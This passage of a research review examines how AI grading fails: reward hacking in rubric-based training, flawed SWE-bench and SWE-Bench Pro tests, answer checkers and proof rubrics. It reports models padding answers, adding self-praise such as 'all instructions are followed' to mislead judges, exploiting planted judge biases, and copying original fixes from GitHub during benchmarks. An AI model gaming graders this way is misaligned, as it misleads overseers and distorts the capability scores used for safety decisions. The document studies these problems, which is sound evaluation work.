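Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained newer Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. For the largest model trained on medical rubrics, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%. On the training rubrics, meanwhile, GPT-4o-mini was awarding about 95% of the marks in science and 98% in medicine.

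The late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little else. In science, every one ran to the length limit. The authors blame criteria that recur across many questions, such as "well-organized", because a trick that satisfies one of them works on all those questions. Shan and Shao similarly describe the problem as overfitting to one fixed rubric, and the remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to hide a random part of the rubric at each step.

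This collapse is more dramatic than the slight drop in reference score that Mahmoud and colleagues saw. It isn't fully independent confirmation, though, because both teams include researchers from Scale AI and used the same weak judge and rubrics from the same collection.

Deliberately planting a bias gives better evidence about cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary judge plus a second judge that added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found a particular feature. They tested four features (a set of specific words, a blessing, a fixed format, and praise of the answer itself) on two datasets, for a total of eight runs. In six runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and the rewarded score kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell.

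All six models trained with a bonus did worse on a related benchmark than a model trained without one, and four did worse than the untrained model. The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. The two training runs differed only in the bonus, so it very probably caused the lower score. But a bonus of 0.5 is large when the researchers count an ordinary score above 0.5 as success, and real biases are usually smaller and harder to isolate.

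The six models took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting the bonus. They started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. On the instruction-following dataset, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. Six runs are few, but the order makes sense, because training rewards a feature that good answers contain even before the model has learned anything about the bonus. For the same reason, a model might exploit a bonus for docstrings sooner if docstrings really are a sign of careful code.

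### Models that praise their own answers

Self-praise also appeared in training runs where nobody had planted it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving a high reward. The reward was all or nothing, so the model couldn't earn partial credit for meeting the easy criteria, but it could earn the full reward if the judge wrongly concluded that it had met them all.

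One prompt asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. A model trained with an off-the-shelf judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points, announced a correction and rewrote the invitation several times until the output broke off. A model trained with a judge that the team had tuned on human verdicts wrote the invitation once, without commentary. This made the answer far more pleasant to read, but it still used about twice as many exclamation points as the prompt allowed.

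Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, had similar trouble at Ant Group with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, especially in the first stages of training. The team looked for answers with suspiciously high rewards and found two habits, praising the user's question ("This is a great question") and praising the answer itself. In later stages, they gave a zero to any answer with either habit. These accounts show that the problem also occurs in larger models, but neither team reports how often.

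Both projects improved their models. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, most of which test writing, emotional intelligence or following instructions. He and colleagues raised the share of answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1% on their own benchmark, using expert-written rubrics and a different judge from the one used in training. Both teams had added safeguards by then, so the gains don't show what training against a rubric would have done without them.

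Answers can also get shorter during rubric-based training. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run for Qwen3-4B-Instruct that used 402 *AdvancedIF* prompts, with a fifth of them held back for testing. On the test prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The score gain is probably a little overstated, because the same test prompts were used to choose which version of the model to keep, but that selection could hardly explain such a large drop in length.

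The difference may lie in what the rubrics contain. *AdvancedIF* prompts specify the format, the length and what to leave out, and their rubrics check those instructions one by one. The prompt therefore contains nearly everything the model will be graded on, and an answer that is too long can fail. A medical question such as "Why am I anaemic?" sets no length limit and doesn't indicate which 26 or so facts, warnings and headings the grader has listed, so a longer answer can earn more marks.

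## Why do coding tests reject working programs?

Coding tests run a program and check the result. A program can do what the user wanted and still fail if the test's author expected something the user never mentioned. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that grades AI agents on real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects.

Each SWE-bench task began on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone reported a problem with a project in a post called an issue, and a developer later submitted a fix along with some tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, or patch, without seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the patch has to pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the developer's fix, so it checks whether the patch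 solves the problem. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch that fails any test in either set gets no credit.

### Tests written for one fix

Developers who write tests for a fix already know what the fix looks like. They want to confirm that it works and to stop later edits from breaking it, so their tests can safely call a function that the fix introduced or check a warning word for word. These tests work well within the project, but they are unfair when a benchmark uses them to grade agents that have never seen the fix.

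OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored an option called `copy`. After discussion, the developers decided to phase the option out, and their test requires a warning that gives the exact version numbers in which this will happen. An agent would fail if it made the option work, or if it guessed that the option was being phased out but worded the warning differently.

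The required detail can also be arbitrary. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, a date menu crashes when a request contains an enormous year. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the test requires the repaired menu to return the string "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. The menu already handles other invalid dates by returning whatever the user submitted. A patch that does the same for enormous years stops the crash but fails the test.

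In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench tasks whose tests reject valid solutions. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and discarded a task if any of them found a serious problem. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one developer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all and chose 500 of the rest for a cleaner benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had fewer difficult tasks, but scores also rose within each level of difficulty, which suggests that the original tests had been rejecting good patches.

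### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The screening missed many problems. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

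The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. The counts in the table follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

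A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject a working program. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's code. A user opened an issue asking for the diagrams to show type hints, which record what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name in its first lines. The issue never mentions that name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, or doesn't use a separate function at all, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so the solution is rejected even if its diagrams are correct.

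The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a solution for n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. The developer who fixed this dealt with two other reported issues in the same change, and also extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other issues.

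If 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, that is 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, since the audit didn't examine the other 362 tasks. But it should be well below the 59.4% found among the 138 audited tasks, because OpenAI chose those for being hard to pass, and unfair tests make tasks harder to pass.

Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same share of all 85 tasks is invalid, they make up about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

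OpenAI's larger team of reviewers found flaws in 59% of its difficult tasks and Epoch AI found them in 35%, which explains part of the disagreement. The rest comes from which tasks each group counted. Brand and Denain's estimate treats a task as sound if three of the five systems solved it, but a system can pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires or remembering the original fix.

Aggarwal and Hu checked the whole benchmark with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read every task's description and tests, without the original fix, and judged whether some reasonable, correct patch would fail. The models agreed that this would happen for 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. In a separate check, both flagged only 4% of tasks that people and agents had found to be fine, so false alarms probably don't account for much of the 23%. This supports OpenAI's higher figure.

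The 23% is a share of tasks. To estimate how many good patches the tests rejected, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the unfair requirements and retested 2,186 patches from 30 leading systems. All of these patches had failed only the tests for the fix. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these are surely wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When Claude had to loosen tests that neither model had objected to, 29% of failed patches passed. If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each system would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit.

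### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its task descriptions list the requirements and the names the tests use, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint. By July 2026, when OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

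According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so some of those may be broken too.

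Strict tests and missing requirements were again among the main problems. Some instructions were also wrong. One task from a library catalogue specifies a precise format for tables of contents. Its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

A test can even require a bug. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post from the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One example comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's "is not one of" check originally did the same thing as its "is one of" check, and the benchmark's tests date from before anyone fixed this. A program passes only if it evaluates "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as false, so a correct program fails.

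OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI has since repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, or 66%. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because nearly half of the 480 needed only changes to the files that run the tests and read the results, or a note about the test environment. A closer comparison is the 141 tasks, or 19%, where the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated.

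### How can a model pass a broken task?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, according to a table in R&D World (2026). If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 70%. Even if Mythos 5 passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents and researchers judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

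Weak tests explain some of these passes. OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests check so little that an incomplete patch can pass. The agents found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69 tasks). If Mythos 5 passed all of those, it still had to pass at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks (15%) by the agents' count, or at least 36 of the other 180 (20%) by the engineers' count.

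Lucky guesses could explain much of this. A narrow test rejects a correct patch only if it differs from the original developer's choice, and models often make the same choice because it's the usual one. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the tests required an unstated detail, such as the order of a list, but nearly every leading system passed. On all the tasks they considered unfair, the 30 leading systems averaged a 31% success rate, compared with 88% on the others. A similar rate on SWE-Bench Pro would more than explain the 80.3%, though some of those passes may have come from memory.

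The original fix always passes, however unfair the tests are, so a model that has memorized it has a great advantage when the tests are narrow. OpenAI saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that it had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes from memory.

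Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. By the same arithmetic, it must have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks, or almost three quarters. It needed to pass a smaller share of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which fits OpenAI's finding that memorised material is much rarer there. But the 95.5% may also mean that some of the 82 tasks were not as close to impossible as OpenAI's reviewers thought.

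An agent with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a drop of 114, or 16% of the benchmark. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the company behind the Cursor code editor, Jain reports that a Claude model looked up the known fix in most of its successful runs and scored lower once the company cut off access.

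The score of 80.3% is therefore compatible with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken. We don't know how much each explanation contributed, and finding out would require comparing Mythos 5's results with OpenAI's verdicts task by task. The models clearly had skill as well. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in Scale AI's revised version without internet access.

Narrow tests can also rank models incorrectly. If two models repair code equally well, the one that has memorised more fixes will score higher, and the gap will be widest on the tasks with the most unfair tests.

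### Patches that pass but aren't good enough

Tests can also accept patches that a project's own developers would reject. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, has studied this twice.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. It passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and would not have accepted any of them without further work. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, whereas the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

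The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used reviewers with more authority. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, to see how strict they were. They approved 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with automated grading.

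Not all these rejections mean that the tests were wrong. The maintainers' main reasons were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem. If the tests are meant to identify working fixes, a clumsy patch that works deserves to pass, and only patches rejected for the second or third reason received false credit. If they are meant to identify patches that a project can use as they stand, patches rejected for any of the three reasons did. METR also notes that the models could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors can. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and later models may well write cleaner code.

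METR's second study seems to contradict OpenAI on false rejection, but their findings may be compatible. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found valid patches for only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR checked whether particular patches were valid, while OpenAI checked whether valid patches could fail. A task can have unfair tests even if every patch submitted so far is wrong. OpenAI's tasks were also unusually hard. And a maintainer might reject a working patch for its style, which METR wouldn't count as a false rejection.

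Adding tests to make up for weak ones can create new narrow tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for writing extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, including some designed to catch plausible but wrong patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers checked the added tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, new tests depended on particular behaviour of the original fix. They corrected or removed those tests, and the final set rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure of 26.8%, but it counts a patch as wrong if any new test distinguishes it from the original fix, so some of those patches may only have handled a case differently where the issue left the choice open.

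### Safety decisions based on these scores

In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" autonomy risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. In its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI again mentioned that such results inform decisions about safety and model releases.

False rejection makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer may add safeguards too late. False credit makes it look more capable, which can lead to needless restrictions, or to people trusting it with code that it can't write reliably. The two errors don't simply cancel out. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a check by the company Datacurve, in which a language model judged patches for 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and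 accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. If those rates applied to every model, a model that really solved a share q of the tasks would get

score = 0.76q + 0.085(1 − q)

| Tasks really solved | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 76% |

The tests would overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, which safety rules mostly concern. A developer who planned to tighten safeguards at a score of 70% wouldn't do so until the model could solve 91% of the tasks.

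These figures are rough. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, its sample was small, and its judge can be wrong. The error rates also can't be the same for every model, since Mythos 5's score of 80.3% is above the maximum under the formula, which is the score of a perfect model. Memorised or copied fixes could push a score above that maximum, and a developer might then overestimate how well the model would do on private code.

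Errors in the tests can also distort how fast models appear to improve. Scores on SWE-bench Verified levelled off near 80%. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score was 83.6%, and scores levelled off because models were running out of tasks they could pass, not because coding ability had levelled off. Mythos 5's score of 95.5% a few months later is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't separate better programming from better recall of the original fixes.

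## How do written rubrics and answer keys reject valid answers?

Written rubrics and answer keys often start from one good answer, just as SWE-bench's tests start from one developer's fix. Whoever writes the rubric or key then has to work out which features of that answer every good answer needs and which were only one person's choice.

### Criteria copied from one answer

*Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics, describes an attempt to have a language model compare answers with an expert's and turn the flaws it found into criteria. The resulting criteria tended to require the same choices the expert had made.

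The problem is especially clear in law exams, where two opposite conclusions can both be sound. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, that German examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. A defensible but weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points.

A judge with a single reference answer can easily reject valid answers that differ from it. On BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, a judge's marks correlated well (0.76) with the average marks of three human graders. But according to Nagl, the judge disagreed with the graders most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference. A judge can therefore correlate well with human graders overall and still make errors, mainly on unusual answers.

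Giving marks for the argument instead of the conclusion helps, but a rubric can still penalize a valid answer. Suppose it gives four points for discussing whether a contract exists and six for working out the damages. A student who argues defensibly that there was no contract has no damages to work out, and so can get at most four points out of ten. Marking that answer out of four would allow full marks for a much shorter piece of work. Nagl, who uses the same numbers in an abstract example, concludes that the examiner has to decide how to make the two paths comparable.

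Two correct proofs of the same result may have very little in common, so a marking scheme based on one can wrongly deduct points from the other. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs by language models for 145 competition problems and had experts grade them from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. One scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, accepts either of two proofs for the final step, but it also gives two points for a pigeonhole argument (if there are more items than boxes, two items must share a box). A grader who followed the scheme literally would deduct those points from a correct proof that didn't need the argument. Ma and colleagues therefore told their experts to use the schemes as a reference and not as a rigid checklist.

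They also compared flexible and strict instructions for language models grading the same proofs. The flexible version let the judge match a valid alternative proof to equivalent steps in the scheme. The strict version required it to penalize any deviation from the scheme. In the table, a positive bias means the judge gave higher marks than the experts did.

| Judge | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict |
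|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |

Strict instructions lowered every judge's marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This made o3's marks too low but improved those of the other two judges, which had been too high. A general drop in marks could have produced this improvement even if the two judges graded alternative proofs no more fairly. The averages don't separate alternative proofs from the rest, so they can't show how many of the lost points came from valid alternatives.

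Other proof graders are now also allowed some flexibility. The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instructs the judge to match a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints, and the one in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) instead collects many reference solutions for each problem and grades a proof against the most similar group. On 90 Olympiad problems, this reduced the average error from 1.76 to 1.58 points out of 7, though some of the gain may come from having any correct solution to compare with. The method also helps less when a proof resembles none of the known solutions.

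Sometimes a rubric's criteria are alternatives, and a response should need to meet only one. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests AI tutors on helping students with challenging behaviour, each criterion describes one evidence-based approach, and a response succeeds if it meets any of them. Requiring several could favour a vague response that mentions every approach over one that applies a single approach well.

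### Right answers in the wrong form

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…. Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which it uses tools), the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed, so it is unknown how much of the 53-point rise came from fixing the rounding problem.

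A grader that accepted any number close enough to the key would have marked 96.12 correct, but how close is close enough depends on the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, mentions a checker that accepted whole numbers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. That is an error of at most 0.01%, which is harmless in a measurement but makes the answer to a counting problem wrong.

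Developers train models in mathematics using automatic checkers that compare the final answer with a key, so the form of the answer matters a great deal. Most checkers use rules to recognize equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, at least 99% of the maths answers that these rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

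The figure for mathematics in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks much worse. A small DeepSeek model wrote four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, and a widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers that had a clearly marked final result. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

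The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, though, not of the correct ones. The model wrote about a million answers. Even if every answer the checker accepted was correct, it rejected about a tenth of the correct answers, and the true rate is higher because some accepted answers were surely wrong. The two studies' results are therefore closer than they seem.

The most common cause of these false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. The next most common causes were formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as writing a range as an interval when the key used an inequality. A checker's settings can matter as much as its rules. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of popular checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted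 95.2%. Models don't usually write answers in such awkward forms, so these rates don't apply to ordinary answers, but they show that two laboratories could get different scores for the same model by configuring the checker differently.

### What false rejection does to training

Xu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and the rule-based checker scored each answer 1 or 0. The training method, GRPO, learns from differences between the scores for the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem when all eight answers get 0. Early in training, the checker marked all eight answers wrong for about half of the problems, while a language model that regraded them did so for only 35%. For about 15% of the problems, then, the model being trained had written a correct answer but learned nothing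 from it.

When the checker accepts only some of the correct answers, training also teaches the model to prefer a particular form. Suppose four of the eight answers are correct, but the checker rejects two of the correct ones because of their notation. The two accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58, so training discourages the two rejected correct answers as much as the four wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that models adapt in this way. Some learned to put their answers in a box that the checker could find, and in an experiment where the checker rejected answers in English, a model switched to Chinese. The score then rises partly because the model has learned which form the checker accepts.

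False rejections did modest harm overall in the one direct comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite from Xu and colleagues. Average accuracy was 51.8% after training with the ordinary checker and 54.5% after training with the false rejections repaired. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The harm can be greater when rejections are concentrated. If the checker rejects every answer in one area of mathematics, the model gets no reward for improving there, and its progress in that area stalls.

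False credit seems to do more damage than false rejection. In a programming experiment, researchers randomly changed the marks so that the two error rates added up to 70%. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false credit, compared with 20.8 with no errors. Random false credit is also less harmful than systematic false credit, because a model can't learn to trigger it on purpose.

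### Solutions nobody foresaw

A grader can also reject an answer for being better than the designer thought possible. In τ²-bench, a model acts as a customer service agent and must follow a company's written policy. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy, although its solution was better for the customer.

Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets but lets any customer pay for an upgrade. The benchmark's designer expects the agent to refuse a change. Instead, the agent offers to upgrade the ticket and then change it, which the rules allow. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can help customers within the written rules, failing this answer is a false rejection. But if the airline wanted to prevent such changes altogether, it might reasonably prefer the refusal, and the main fault would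 be in its policy. Anthropic judges the solution from the customer's side, and it was assessing its own model.

Anthropic recommends grading an agent's result instead of requiring it to use particular tools in a particular order, because agents often find valid approaches that the designer didn't expect. This helps only if the grading criteria accept more than one good result. A check that the original booking hasn't changed would still fail an agent that offered an upgrade. Some steps also matter in themselves. An agent that pays a refund without checking the customer's identity has made a serious mistake, even if the customer was entitled to the money.

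### No marks for "I don't know"

Most answer keys give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses on the other 40 and, on average, gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second answers "I don't know" to those 40 and gets nothing wrong. The key ranks the first model higher, although many users would prefer the second.

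A penalty of c points for a wrong answer changes the expected score of a guess to

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

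The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the harm it would do, which is small in a pub quiz but can be serious when the question is about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the prompt, because it determines how confident the model should be before answering.

Rubrics for longer answers can discourage guessing if they include a criterion that is met only when the answer makes no false claims. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use, stating an essential fact earns 1.0 and avoiding misinformation earns 0.9. A correct guess then earns 1.9, a wrong one earns nothing, and leaving the fact out earns 0.9, so guessing raises the expected score when the guess has more than a 47% chance of being right. But if the answer already contains another error, the 0.9 is lost and a further wrong guess doesn't lower the score.

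If "I don't know" earned half a point, a model could score 50% without answering any questions. Penalizing wrong answers instead avoids this, because abstaining still earns nothing.

### When experts disagree

A fair expert would accept the rejected answers described so far, but sometimes experts disagree with each other. In one German study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice law exams using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

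A detailed rubric can reduce this spread. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one. But experts can apply a rubric consistently without agreeing with what it rewards. If one expert writes the rubric and everyone follows it, the marks no longer reflect the others' objections. Language models may not preserve minority views either. In a study of Thai bar exam answers, three examiners disagreed on points the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the majority's interpretation, and none reproduced the minority interpretation, which was also defensible.

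Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined moral dilemmas, where disagreement is even more likely. The MoReBench benchmark grades models on such dilemmas against rubrics written by professional philosophers, and even leading models had scored poorly. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the rubrics were partly to blame, so they had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. A language model then checked which of the philosophers' points appeared in the new rubrics.

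On 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers had earned only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models could identify many considerations that their answers had left out.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers had left out. In one dilemma, a music journalist considers writing about a favourite band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct. The philosopher's rubric gives marks for noting that another journalist might write the article anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric omits this point but gives marks for noting that being a lifelong fan could bias the journalist. Both points are relevant, and a good answer could make only one of them and lose marks under the other rubric.

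Zhu and Lazar then checked the philosophers' 11,450 criteria against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of them. For a dilemma about whether to take medication, the rubric required the answer to explain that refusing leaves the therapist "with an unclear path forward". The new version requires only the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. Across 13 models, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

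This is good evidence that many of the criteria were too narrow, but it doesn't show that 89.3% is the fairer score. A more general criterion is usually easier to meet, so some of the new marks may be false credit. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2%. The models may be that similar on these dilemmas, or the new criteria may be so easy to meet that they hide the difference. The 44% also depends on GPT-5.4's strict reading of the rule. In a separate check of 100 dilemmas, three models all agreed that a criterion was too narrow in 23.8% of cases.

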